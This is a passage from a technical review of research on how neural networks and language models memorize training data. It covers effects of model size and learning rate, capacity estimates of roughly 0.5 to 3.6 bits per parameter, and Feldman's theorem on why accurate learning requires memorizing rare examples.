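Nguyen and colleagues traced the effect to the different roles of two kinds of layer. Attention layers gather information from earlier positions in a sequence, and feed-forward layers then process it at each position. By the end of training on the new sequences, the one-layer models had forgotten the old ones. But when the researchers restored the feed-forward layers from before the switch and kept the newer attention layers, accuracy on the old sequences rose above chance again. This suggests the feed-forward layers store the sequences, while the attention layers learn a reusable way of identifying them. Nguyen and colleagues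 propose that larger models memorize faster because their attention layers can pass on more information. A simplified mathematical model of this arrangement also relearned faster after a switch, and the speedup was greater when it had more attention heads, the units that gather the information.

The experiment therefore shows that larger models can store items faster even when better prediction is no help. Because there were no rules to find, it cannot show whether larger models tend to store items when they could learn rules instead. Nguyen and colleagues also used the same learning rate for all model sizes, and their largest models failed to converge at that rate.

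### Unequal learning rates and stopping points

The learning rate can reverse a comparison between model sizes. *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied memorization during fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. In one test, the researchers fine-tuned Pythia models with 70 million, 160 million and 1 billion parameters on student essays containing names, email addresses and phone numbers. They then measured how well they could tell these details from similar ones in unseen essays by comparing the probabilities each model gave them.

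When all three models had the same learning rate, the largest memorized the most at each of the three rates tested. But when the researchers trained the two smaller models at ten times the largest model's rate, the largest appeared to memorize less than the smallest. Memorization rose with the learning rate in 14 of 15 series of runs across the datasets. Higher rates mostly left more memorization even at the same training loss, so longer effective training does not explain all of the increase.

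Developers often lower the learning rate as models grow. Tirumala and colleagues lowered it from 0.0006 for their smallest model to 0.0001 for their largest, which would tend to hide faster memorization in the larger models. They also trained some of the sizes at the same several learning rates, and at each rate the larger models still reached 90% memorization in fewer passes. Comparing sizes at the same rate is not perfectly fair either, since the best rate can differ between sizes. However, the number of passes changed little near each model's best rate, so the choice of rate probably does not explain their result.

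The effect of size also depends on when training stops. When Ustaomeroglu and colleagues stopped each run at its lowest loss on held-out data, they found no consistent effect of size across their datasets. On the essays, the 160-million-parameter model usually memorized the least, because it reached its lowest loss after only one or two passes. On a set of 20 medical cases, memorization rose from about 0.3 at 70 million parameters to about 0.8 at 410 million and above, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect detection. But each size was run only once, and there were only 20 diagnoses to detect.

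Size made little difference in a third test, which used invented job applications. An unstated rule determined a number for each applicant from other details in the application, and the researchers tried five rules of varying difficulty. Models of all three sizes learned only the easiest rule. With the training recipe fixed, the measure averaged about 0.25 for every size at the lowest held-out loss, and about 0.55 after much longer training. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues conclude that, in this test, size mostly changed how fast the models memorized.

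### Individual facts against shared categories

To find out whether larger models favour storage, researchers need data that a model can either store item by item or summarize with a rule. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, built such a dataset from eight invented entities with names like "bisder" and "ruper". The entities belong to a tree of categories, and those in the same category share properties, which gives 48 pairs of an entity and a shared property. A model could store all 48 pairs or derive them from 14 facts about categories and each entity's place in the tree.

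The researchers mixed sentences about these entities into the continued training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and of OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion. They gave one entity an extra property that the text never linked to that entity's closest neighbour. They then checked whether the model gave the neighbour a higher probability of having this property than of having properties from other categories. The difference in log-probability measures how far the model generalizes within the category. When they removed the shared properties from the training text, the difference disappeared, so it depends on the categories.

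After the same amount of training data, larger models generalized less along the category. In the Pythia family, larger models memorized the stated facts faster and generalized more slowly over the first 1,000 updates. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a large model stores the facts so quickly that learning the categories helps it little, while a small model can't store them fast enough and has to rely on what the entities share.

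Greater sample efficiency alone does not explain this result, because a model that learned everything faster should also have learned the categories faster. Greater size also has a different effect from more training. When Sobotka and colleagues repeated the experiment from earlier and later checkpoints of the same models, the checkpoints with more prior training mostly generalized more strongly.

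Still, weaker generalization on this test may not mean that a model failed to learn the rule. The neighbour appears thousands of times in the training text, never with the extra property, so a model that fits the text closely would likely assign the combination a low probability. A more direct test would withhold one of the shared properties from a single entity and measure whether larger models take longer to infer it. The learning rates came from each model's original training schedule and may have differed between sizes, which could also have affected the comparison.

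The job applications provide some evidence in the other direction, because faster storage did not stop larger models from learning a rule that covered every case. Larger models applied the easiest rule more accurately to applicants they had not seen, and at the lowest held-out loss the models had memorized almost none of the numbers that this rule produces. Larger models stored items faster in both natural text and random bits, but the evidence that they do so at the expense of a shorter rule comes mainly from one experiment with eight invented entities.

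## How many bits a model can store per parameter

Counting bits detects partial storage that recall tests miss. Totaling the bits over a whole training set also shows whether there is a limit to how much a model of a given size can store. Morris and colleagues designed their measure to find this limit, which they call capacity.

### Separating storage from generalization

The entropy of a dataset *X*, or *H*(*X*), is the average number of bits it takes to encode. Someone who already has the trained model *M* needs fewer bits, *H*(*X* | *M*). Morris and colleagues define total memorization as the difference:

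total memorization = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *M*)

This total includes everything the model has learned about the data, from spelling to individual phone numbers. Unintended memorization is only the number of bits that *M* saves for someone who already has *R*, the reference model that stands in for the true source:

unintended memorization = *H*(*X* | *R*) − *H*(*X* | *R*, *M*)

The rest of the total is generalization.

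Entropy is an average over all the datasets a source might produce, but an experimenter has only one dataset and one trained model. Morris and colleagues therefore switch to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. No algorithm can compute this length in general, so they approximate it by the length of the string's arithmetic code under a model. When both models are available, they use whichever gives the shorter code.

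Suppose a passage takes 700 bits to encode without a model, 250 with the reference model and 210 with the trained model. Total memorization is 490 bits, of which 40 are unintended memorization and 450 are generalization. If the passage took 260 bits with the trained model, the reference model would give the shorter code and unintended memorization would be zero.

### Measuring capacity with random strings

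Morris and colleagues first trained models on random strings, which ruled out generalization because no sequence helps to predict another. They drew each token uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and a 64-token sequence carried 704. They also knew the exact distribution that generated the strings, so they didn't have to estimate a reference model. If a trained model encodes a sequence in fewer than 704 bits, it must have stored something about that sequence.

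The paper covers hundreds of models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, but the capacity estimate comes from small models with the GPT-2 architecture, one to eight layers, and roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters. The researchers trained each on datasets of increasing size, for a million updates with 2,048 sequences per update. Models stored small datasets completely, but as the datasets grew, the number of bits stored levelled off. The researchers took the highest number as the model's capacity.

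A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25.1 million bits, equivalent to 35,700 complete sequences. That is 3.65 bits per parameter, and a line fitted across the models gave 3.64. Individual models ranged from 2.86 to 3.94. When the researchers changed the sequence length or the vocabulary, the fitted figure predicted how much a model would store with an average error below 2%.

Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers when training these models doubled the space each parameter occupies. Average capacity rose only 9%, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision stored no data.

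The estimates are lower bounds, because training may not find the parameters that store the most. Too little training can also reduce the estimates. In one set of runs, a million updates made about 256 passes over a dataset of 8 million sequences, and the total stored was only a little over half the plateau. The researchers expected further training to raise the total.

### Ordinary text and double descent

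Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with 64-token sequences from FineWeb, a filtered collection of web pages. They removed all duplicate sequences, which eliminated the repeated passages that dominate recall tests. For text they needed a reference model, so they used a model of the same size trained on the whole dataset, and an "oracle", the model with the best compression, which could be much larger.

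Unintended memorization, measured against the oracle, rose with the size of the training set until it neared the model's capacity, then fell. The researchers think the model replaces details of individual passages with patterns that help on many passages. Recall also fell as training sets grew. Given a 32-token prompt, models trained on very small sets reproduced every training sequence. Models trained on very large sets completed training sequences at almost the same rate as unseen ones, so their remaining successes were due to predictable text.

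The experiment also produced double descent, in which error on new data falls as the model or dataset grows, rises near the point where the model can only just fit its training data, and then falls again. Morris and colleagues measured both dataset size and model capacity in bits, using the reference model's code length for the dataset and their capacity estimate for the model. Test loss rose as the size of the dataset approached the model's capacity, and fell quickly once the dataset exceeded it. On text, the fall began at about 100,000 sequences, depending on the size of the model.

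They suggest that a model with no room to store each passage separately has to share information between passages, which leads it to generalize. If so, a model ten times larger needs about ten times as much data to reach that point. On a fixed dataset, larger models would then be more likely to store examples individually, which would count against the simplicity claim.

But models can also generalize when they have more than enough capacity to memorize their training data. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained two-layer models on half of all division problems modulo a prime number. A model can memorize the answers one by one or learn a rule that also works on the other half. Small models generalized without delay, even when their estimated capacity was well above what they needed to memorize the answers. Larger models often memorized the answers first and generalized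 only later, a delay known as grokking.

To explain the difference, Song and Ye measured how long each model took to learn the division rule, and how long it took to memorize random answers with the same number of bits. As models grew, memorization time fell faster than generalization time. The model size at which the two times crossed correlated with the size at which grokking began, but did not equal it. So what a model does with spare capacity seems to depend on whether it memorizes the answers or learns the rule first.

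The number of passes needed to memorize a dataset depended mainly on the fraction *f* of the model's capacity that the dataset would fill. For fractions up to about a half, it was roughly 12 × *e* to the power 11.1*f*. A dataset that fills 50% of a model's capacity therefore takes about 3,100 passes to memorize. In a model five times larger, the same dataset fills 10% of capacity and takes about 37 passes. This may partly explain why larger models memorize faster, although the formula is only a fit to small models.

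In the first version of their paper, Morris and colleagues wrote that grokking begins when a model's capacity fills. In the version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, *How much can language models memorize?*, they wrote only that models begin to generalize at that point. The newer wording fits the division experiments better, because grokking occurred in those experiments in models with spare capacity.

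Models store more about some passages of ordinary text than others. In a model with 20 million parameters trained past its capacity, Morris and colleagues found that passages with rarer words had higher unintended memorization. The passage with the rarest words was in Japanese, and the model could reproduce all of it from a single token. Of the 20 most memorized passages, 17 contained text in languages other than English. The dataset had no duplicates, so duplication cannot explain this. Part of the effect may come from the measure, since unusual text takes more bits to encode under the reference model, so the trained model can save more bits on it. The result is still direct evidence that models store rare examples when they have little spare capacity.

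### What the capacity of a large model amounts to

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. If this capacity is spread evenly over 15 trillion training tokens, it comes to about 0.002 bits per token, or 0.12 bits for a 64-token passage.

Morris and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of different sizes and tested them with membership inference. On the smallest dataset, the model had a capacity of about 300 bits per sequence and the test scored 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing. On the largest, it had about 33 bits per sequence and the test scored 0.55. At only 0.12 bits per passage, this test would not detect the average passage.

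However, a model can still store some passages completely when the average is low. Suppose the 8-billion-parameter model used all its capacity on 50-token strings that take 150 bits each. It could hold 192 million of them, or 9.6 billion tokens, which is 0.06% of the corpus. At the same 3 bits per token, a book of 100,000 tokens would take 300,000 bits, or about 0.001% of the model's capacity.

As an example of this kind, Nguyen and colleagues cite commercial language models that can reproduce much of the first *Harry Potter* book when prompted with the opening of its first chapter. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) likewise describes memorization as compression that preserves certain training data with high fidelity. The figure of 192 million is an upper limit for strings that each take that many bits, because a useful model also uses its parameters for grammar, general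 knowledge and everything else it does.

### Why other estimates differ

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimated how many bits of usable facts, rather than exact strings, a model can store. They generated biographies of invented people, with details such as birth date, university and employer. Each person's details take about 47.6 bits. In a dataset of 10 million people with names drawn from 160 million possibilities, each name adds 4 bits, so the whole dataset contains 516 million bits.

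Among models with 1 million to 500 million parameters, the best stored at least 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and none stored more than 2.3. A model with about 258 million parameters could therefore store the facts about all 10 million people. When each fact appeared only 100 times, peak capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter.

This estimate counts only the names and details, not what the model learned about how the biographies are worded. The model also had to recall the facts outside their original sentences, for example when asked for someone's birthday. Both restrictions probably help explain why the figure is below 3.6. Reducing the parameters to 8 bits each after training hardly affected capacity, while reducing them to 4 bits lowered it to 0.7 bits per parameter. The 8-bit result agrees with the finding that training at higher precision adds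 little storage.

Two studies with random data give still lower figures. Song and Ye found about 0.785 bits per parameter, but they counted only the information in the labels, which is about 6.8 bits for a random answer modulo 113. They did not count the information the model needs to recognize which problem an answer belongs to. Nguyen and colleagues estimated 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter for their random bit sequences, but did not count any information from sequences below their 90% threshold.

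The number of times each sequence appeared in training differed even more. During training of the 12-layer models of Nguyen and colleagues, the sequence at rank 10,000 appeared about 420 times and the one at rank 100,000 about 42 times. The 6.86-million-parameter model of Morris and colleagues would have trained on each sequence about 57,000 times if the dataset were just large enough to fill its capacity.

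*How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, October 2026) seems at first to contradict the idea of a fixed number of bits per parameter. The researchers trained one-layer models on random facts made up of a subject, a relation and an object, and searched for the smallest width (the number of values representing each token) at which a model got every fact right. As the number of facts rose from 45 to 49,920, this width grew only logarithmically.

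But every entity in these facts had its own token, so adding entities also enlarged the embedding table, which stores one vector per token. For the largest dataset, which had 16,640 entities, a width of 19 was enough. At that width, the embedding table had about 316,000 parameters and the model's other layers had only 4,617. Naming one of 16,640 objects takes 14 bits, so the dataset's 49,920 facts contain about 700,000 bits, or 2.2 per parameter. This figure stayed between 2.04 and 2.19 for the six largest datasets, so storage grew almost in proportion to the total number of parameters.

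In another experiment, Basareh and colleagues kept the number of facts at 9,216 and changed the vocabulary. With 9,216 entities and one relation, a width of 6 was enough. With 96 entities and 96 relations, the model needed a width of 45. We calculate from the parameter counts that these models stored about 2.2 and 1.8 bits per parameter. So when the embedding table was small, the other layers had to grow to make up for it. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026), models with 16 relations memorized everything at a width of 128 when the embeddings were trained, but needed at least 512 when the embeddings were random and fixed, which also suggests that the embeddings store facts.

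| Study | What the models stored | What counted | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random token strings | Bits saved on every token | About 3.6 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | Names and details | About 2 after 1,000 exposures, 1 after 100 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts | Objects, with every fact correct | 2.04 to 2.19 for larger datasets |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | Bits saved on the labels | About 0.8 |
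| Nguyen and colleagues | Random 100-bit sequences | Sequences at least 90% correct | 0.5 to 1 |

The estimates differ by up to a factor of about seven, but within most of these studies capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, found the same relation when they counted facts instead of bits. They trained models on a table of company information and recorded the largest number of facts that each could recall with at least 95% accuracy. A line fitted to their smaller models predicted the capacity of a model about eight times larger. The relation is regular enough that *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses factual recall to estimate the sizes of models whose developers don't disclose them.

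Lu and colleagues also trained models on Wikidata, a public database of about 15 billion facts. They estimated that a model would need 1 trillion parameters, not counting embeddings, to memorize all of it in 100 passes, or about 67 parameters per fact. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models stored 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures. At that rate, 67 parameters would hold more than all the details of one invented person, so the Wikidata models were probably storing facts inefficiently. More training would help, since capacity in the company experiments kept rising until about 1,000 passes.

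### What limits these estimates

Unlike measuring capacity on random strings, measuring unintended memorization of text requires an estimated reference model. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) points out that a model can give a passage a shorter code than the reference does because it saw that passage, because it learned reusable patterns better, or both. A weak reference model can therefore make generalization look like memorization.

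A strong reference model can make measured memorization too low. The reference models that Morris and colleagues used for text had trained on the whole dataset, including the passages in the smaller training sets. Suppose a passage takes 250 bits to encode under a model that knows the language but never saw the passage, 220 under the trained model, and 200 under a reference model that did see it. The trained model may have stored 30 bits about the passage, but comparing it with the reference model gives zero. Part of the fall in unintended memorization on large datasets may therefore come from the choice of reference model. Recall, which is measured without a reference model, also fell to the level of unseen text, which suggests that some of the decline is real.

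Applying the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter to large models is a long extrapolation. An 8-billion-parameter model is 400 times larger than the largest model in the random-string experiment. Morris and colleagues trained models with 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, but only to check a formula that predicts membership-inference scores from the ratio of capacity to dataset size. Most predictions were close, and the largest miss was a predicted score of 0.75 against an observed 0.66. This supports the idea that capacity grows in proportion to size, but it does not confirm the figure of 3.6, because the formula's fitted constants would adjust to compensate if every model's capacity were only 2 bits per parameter.

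Capacity is also only an upper limit on what a model stores. Researchers measure it by training models for many passes over data on which they can lower their loss only by memorizing. Lu and colleagues found that models memorized almost no facts accurately in fewer than about 35 passes. Junk data can also reduce storage. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, capacity for useful facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Adding a special token at the start of the useful text reduced the drop to a factor of two. A model trained on ordinary web pages may therefore store far less about rare facts than its size would allow.

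Capacity also doesn't show whether a model stores facts that it could derive from others. To test this, Lu and colleagues trained models to recall a company's legal representative from its name, and the company from the representative. Learning both directions of the same facts was about as hard as learning one direction for one set of facts and the reverse for another. The models also didn't save space on facts that they could have calculated, such as the difference between two companies' longitudes. They did save space on closely related attributes of one company, such as its type and the code for that type.

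The training procedure may explain why models appear to store individual cases even when a short rule would cover them. Basareh and colleagues tested datasets in which some facts followed from others through symmetry or a chain of two relations. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, models needed the same width for these datasets as for random facts. When they also tuned settings such as weight decay and the learning-rate schedule, the structured datasets needed smaller models at every dataset size from 360 facts upward. Lu and colleagues saw similar results in the reversed-fact test at 30 million and 41 million parameters, but that range is too narrow to show whether larger models are more likely to store facts they could derive.

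## The argument that accurate learning requires memorizing rare examples

Models can store far more about individual examples than accurate prediction seems to need. Feldman argues that some of this storage is unavoidable. He shows that when data have a long tail, any learning algorithm that comes close to the best achievable accuracy has to fit many of the rare examples, including some that will never be useful. It has to memorize any of these whose labels can't be inferred from the rest of the data.

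### The memorization score

Let *A* be a learning algorithm, *S* its training set, and *h* the model it produces. Example *i* consists of an input *x*ᵢ and a label *y*ᵢ. Its memorization score is:

mem(*A*, *S*, *i*) = Pr[*h*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ when *A* trains on *S*] − Pr[*h*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ when *A* trains on *S* without example *i*]

The probabilities reflect random choices in training, such as the starting values of the parameters. Suppose 95 of 100 models label a photograph correctly when it is in their training data, and 20 of 100 do when it is left out and the rest of the data is the same. The score is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. Feldman counts a label as memorized when the score exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.5.

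The average memorization score over a training set is almost exactly the expected gap between accuracy on training examples and accuracy on new ones, so a large gap shows that the algorithm memorizes many labels. For example, a classifier with 100% training accuracy and 75% test accuracy has an average score of about 0.25. The score measures only the memorization of labels, so it would not detect details of the photograph itself that a model could also retain.

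### Feldman's model and theorem

In Feldman's model, the data come from *N* subpopulations, each with one correct label. The model assigns each subpopulation a frequency drawn at random from a list of possible frequencies, called the prior, then divides the frequencies by their total so that they add up to 1. The learner may know the prior, but it doesn't know which subpopulation has which frequency. It sees *n* examples and then has to label a new one.

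A subpopulation with frequency α appears exactly once among the *n* examples with probability *n*α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹. The quantity τ₁ is the average frequency when each possible value counts in proportion to this probability:

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

E is an average over the frequencies a subpopulation could have, so τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that the learner has seen exactly once. This is also the chance that the next example comes from that subpopulation. τ₂ is the same quantity for a subpopulation seen twice, and so on.

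Feldman's theorem states that for every learning algorithm:

expected error ≥ optimal error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons it gets wrong) + τ₂ × (expected number of subpopulations seen twice that it gets wrong) + …

The optimal error is the lowest that any algorithm could reach with the same data. It can be well above zero, since no algorithm can reliably predict the labels of subpopulations missing from the data.

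The proof splits the expected error into one term per subpopulation. Each term is the chance that the model gets the subpopulation's label wrong, multiplied by the subpopulation's expected frequency given the training data. The proof assumes that labels carry no information about frequencies, so the expected frequency depends only on how many times the subpopulation has appeared. For unseen subpopulations, the best any algorithm can do is guess the most likely label. For the others, repeating the label in the training data is always right. Every mistake on a subpopulation in the training set therefore adds that subpopulation's expected frequency to the error, and no improvement on other subpopulations can make up for it.

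Suppose a training set has 50,000 examples, of which 10,000 are singletons, and τ₁ is 1/(2*n*), or 1 in 100,000. Each singleton that the model gets wrong lowers its accuracy by 0.001 percentage points, so getting all 10,000 wrong lowers it by 10 points.

A Zipf distribution gives similar numbers. In the earlier Zipf example, where 17% of the 50,000 draws were singletons, Feldman calculates that τ₁ is about 0.47/*n*, so getting every singleton wrong would add 8 percentage points to the error. With ten equally likely classes, a learner that guesses on singletons gets 90% of them wrong, which adds about 7 points to an optimal error of about 15%.

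Failing to memorize rare examples barely reduces accuracy if the distribution has a short tail. Suppose there are 5,000 equally common subpopulations. Each appears ten times on average in 50,000 examples, and only about two appear exactly once. Each has a frequency of 1/5,000, so getting those two wrong lowers accuracy by 0.04 percentage points.

A dataset can also have many singletons that hardly affect accuracy. Suppose 100 common subpopulations make up half the data, and 1.25 billion rare ones make up the other half. About 25,000 of the 50,000 examples are then singletons, but each represents a subpopulation with a frequency of 1 in 2.5 billion. Getting them all wrong adds only 0.001 percentage points to the error rate. The theorem implies a substantial loss of accuracy only when subpopulations with frequencies near 1/*n* make up a sizeable share of the data, because these can appear just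 once in the dataset and still be common enough to come up again.

### The premises

**Singletons have substantial weight.** Feldman points to image datasets in which people have labelled finer categories. In SUN, a collection of photographs with labelled objects, a few kinds of object are common and many are rare, and the same is true of the ways a bus or a person can be partly hidden. This is good evidence that long tails exist, but it doesn't give a value for τ₁, because subpopulations in Feldman's account depend on how the learning algorithm represents its inputs and need not match categories that people recognize.

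The theorem also assumes that a model that labels a training photograph correctly will label similar photographs the same way, which Feldman calls coupling. Any single photograph has almost no chance of turning up again, so without coupling, one could change a model's answers on its training examples without affecting its accuracy on new data. Feldman proves that coupling holds for nearest-neighbour methods when subpopulations are well separated, and for some linear classifiers with high-dimensional inputs. He argues that it is likely for neural networks but does not prove it. If coupling is partial, each mistake on a training example adds proportionally less to the error on new data.

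**The learner can't tell useful singletons from useless ones.** Suppose 25,000 subpopulations with a frequency of 1/50,000 each make up half the data, and the 1.25 billion extremely rare ones again make up the rest. A training set of 50,000 examples then has about 9,200 singletons from the first group and 25,000 from the second. Memorizing the 9,200 adds 18 percentage points of accuracy, while memorizing the 25,000 adds 0.001. A learner that knew the frequencies would ignore the 25,000, but one that knows only the prior has to memorize all 34,200 to be sure of including the 9,200 useful ones.

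The same reasoning applies to wrong labels. If a singleton's label is 90% likely to be right and the next likeliest label has a probability of 5%, repeating the given label is still the best strategy. Failing to do so raises the expected error by τ₁ multiplied by the difference, 0.85. An algorithm therefore has to memorize some wrong labels. This does not justify memorizing the label of the dog labelled "toaster" if the training set has plenty of similar dogs, because those reveal the correct label and memorizing the wrong one can reduce accuracy.

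The theorem is about fitting singletons, which means getting them right after training on them. Fitting a singleton requires memorizing it only when its label is hard to predict from the other examples. Otherwise, the model can fit it with a memorization score near zero. Feldman gives two main reasons why the label might be hard to predict. It may be unpredictable from the rest of the data, or there may be a simple rule that the algorithm can't find with the computation it has. The second reason matters for the simplicity claim, because a learner could then need to memorize cases that a short rule covers.

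Under the theorem, a model must memorize to reach near-optimal accuracy, but a developer may accept lower accuracy to avoid memorization. Differential privacy, for example, limits how much any one training example can affect the trained model. Feldman cites classifiers of house-number photographs that reached 82.7% accuracy with differential privacy and 92.8% without it. Under his theory, the long tail of rare examples explains part of such gaps, although weaker training methods probably explain some too.

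Limiting memorization can also reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others. Feldman considers an example with ten classes and two groups, each with 5,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law. The larger group has 50,000 training examples and the smaller has 10,000. Capping every memorization score at 0.5 lowers accuracy by about 1.5 points for the larger group and about 3.5 points for the smaller one.

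The theorem may also understate the benefit of memorizing. In Feldman's model, a memorized example helps only with its own subpopulation. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorizing rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

### Whether more data or pretraining changes the argument

More data can turn singletons into subpopulations with several examples. The learner can then predict their labels from one another more easily, and can better tell which kinds are common enough to matter. In the Zipf example with 50,000 subpopulations, increasing the number of examples from 50,000 to 500,000 reduces the error from getting every singleton wrong from 8 points to about 3.6. But new data often bring new kinds of example. If the number of subpopulations also grows tenfold, the error falls only to about 6.8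 points. More data therefore weakens the argument a lot if the tail is finite and well sampled, but only slightly if new subpopulations keep appearing.

*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports an experiment consistent with this argument. A training penalty that stops memorization left an image classifier unable to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images and had mixed effects on larger classes.

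Pretraining, or training on a broad collection of data before learning a particular task, should weaken the argument in similar ways. A model already trained on thousands of bird photographs may recognize a species without memorizing the label of its only photograph in the new dataset. It may also recognize a corrupted photograph as useless. Feldman assumes that the learner has no prior information about how common any particular subpopulation is, but a pretrained model would often have some.

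However, the pretraining data also contain rare examples. An example is no longer a singleton in the combined dataset if other pretraining data make it predictable, but a fact that appears only once in the whole collection still is. Some of these facts, such as a person's date of birth, don't follow from anything else. Pretraining therefore probably shifts much of the need to memorize to an earlier stage of training, and removes it only where new cases share patterns with old ones.

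### Tasks that require storing whole examples

Memorizing a label takes only a few bits, but language models can reproduce long passages. Brown, Bun and colleagues proved in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (2021) that in some tasks an accurate learner has to retain nearly all the information in many of its training examples, including details irrelevant to the task.

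They measure *I*(*X*; *M* | *P*), the number of bits that the model *M* reveals about the training set *X* to someone who already knows the true source *P*. This is unintended memorization, measured with the exact source instead of an estimate. For *n* examples of *d* bits each, they describe tasks in which every near-optimal learner must retain a constant fraction of the dataset's *nd* bits.

One of the tasks resembles language modelling. Each subpopulation has a reference string of *d* random bits. A training example contains the name of a subpopulation and a noisy copy of the start of its string, cut off at a random point, and the learner has to predict the next bit. A new example can be cut off anywhere, so any bit in the training example could be the answer, and the learner has to store them all.

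The irrelevant part of each example is the noise, which doesn't help with prediction. Suppose the strings have 1,000 bits, and copying flips each bit with a probability of 10%. The average example contains about 500 bits, and it takes about 235 bits to record which of them are wrong. A learner that has seen only one copy of the string can't identify these errors, so it stores them along with everything else. With many copies, it could take a majority vote at each position and discard the errors.

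In another task, the learner must name the cluster that a string belongs to. Each cluster fixes the bits at a small number of positions and leaves the rest random. With only one example from a cluster, the learner can't tell which positions are fixed, so it has to compare new strings with a large part of that example. Brown and colleagues trained simple classifiers on synthetic data of this kind and recovered over 97% of the singletons' bits on average by querying the trained models.

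The constructions depend on few examples of each subpopulation. With 1,000 equally common subpopulations and 1,000 examples, about 368 subpopulations appear exactly once. With 10,000 examples, an average of fewer than one does, and the proof establishes almost nothing. Brown and colleagues therefore match the number of subpopulations to the size of the training set. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes such cases as extreme because subpopulations with a single example dominate them.

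The proofs also assume that subpopulations are independent, so learning about one doesn't help with learning about another. This is a strong simplification for language, where passages share grammar and subject matter. Brown and colleagues think weaker versions of the result would hold without this assumption if examples mix useful and irrelevant information and the learner can't separate them.

### How quickly the requirement falls with more examples

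Brown and colleagues' bound covers subpopulations with a single example. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) analyzes subpopulations with more than one. The learner sees *n* examples from a cluster and must then distinguish points in the cluster from background points.

The proof uses the fact that two points from the same cluster are only weakly correlated. A model can learn about a new point only through its training examples, so at most a small fraction ρ of the information it holds about those examples applies to the new point. Accurate classification requires some fixed amount of information about the new point, perhaps one bit, so the model must hold at least about 1/ρ bits about the training data. In the main example, the points come from bell-shaped clusters in *d* dimensions, and ρ for one training example is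 about 1/*d*. The model must then hold on the order of *d* bits to have one useful bit about a new point. Less than half of this total is information about the cluster itself, and the rest is memorization of the particular example.

With *n* examples in a cluster, the requirement falls to about *d*/*n* bits for the whole cluster. Ten examples reduce the total to a tenth and the average per example to a hundredth. A simple algorithm nearly achieves this bound as long as *n* is below about the square root of *d*. In a version with binary data, the requirement drops almost to zero soon after *n* passes that point.

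The requirement falls much faster in Brown and colleagues' cluster task, roughly as *d*/2²ⁿ. Each new example rules out half of the random positions that had seemed fixed. This roughly doubles the share of fixed positions among those that remain, and the storage requirement varies inversely with the square of that share, so each additional example cuts it to about a quarter. Going from one example to five reduces it by a factor of about 256, compared with 5 for the bell-shaped clusters. For some kinds of data, then, a few more examples can remove most of the need to store whole examples.

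When the data contain many clusters, each contributes to the total according to how many examples it has, and those with the fewest contribute the most. The conclusion about rare data therefore still holds, but the effect weakens gradually as a cluster gains examples instead of being limited to singletons. Feldman and colleagues also discuss a bound that Livni proved in 2024 for a different problem, convex optimization. That bound also falls as data increase, but they think the decline is mostly an artifact of the proof, since natural near-optimal algorithms for that problem hold on the order of *d* bits no matter how many examples they have.

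Another line of work studies how much memory a learner needs while it trains. *Strong Memory Lower Bounds for Learning Natural Models* (2022) proves lower bounds that apply even if the finished model is small and the learner does only slightly better than guessing. However, these bounds don't show that the finished model retains its training examples.

### The missing premise about model size

Feldman's theorem is about learning algorithms and does not involve the number of parameters. The optimal error is the same whether the model is large or small, because it is the best that any algorithm could do with the data. Brown and colleagues come closer to a claim about size, since a model that holds *nd* bits must be at least *nd* bits in size. For some of their tasks, a far smaller model would be just as accurate if the learner had enough data to build it. Their result sets a minimum size for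 accuracy when data are scarce, but it does not imply that models above the minimum memorize more as they grow.

We can conclude that larger models are more accurate because they memorize more only if we also assume that they fit singletons smaller models don't, and that they do so by memorizing them. If τ₁ is 1 in 100,000, and a small model gets 10,000 singletons wrong while a large one gets 2,000 wrong, the large model is 8 percentage points more accurate, given equal performance on everything else.

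If a small image classifier fails to fit its labels, lack of space probably isn't the reason. With 50,000 examples and ten classes, recording one label as an exception takes about 19 bits. All 10,000 singleton labels therefore need roughly 190,000 bits, which would fit in about 53,000 parameters at 3.6 bits each, the capacity of small language models. Storing whole examples, the kind of memorization Brown and colleagues studied, takes far more space. An uncompressed colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels takes 1.2 million bits, so 10,000 of them would need over 3 billion parameters. This figure is only illustrative, because photographs compress well and Brown and colleagues proved their result for artificial bit strings.

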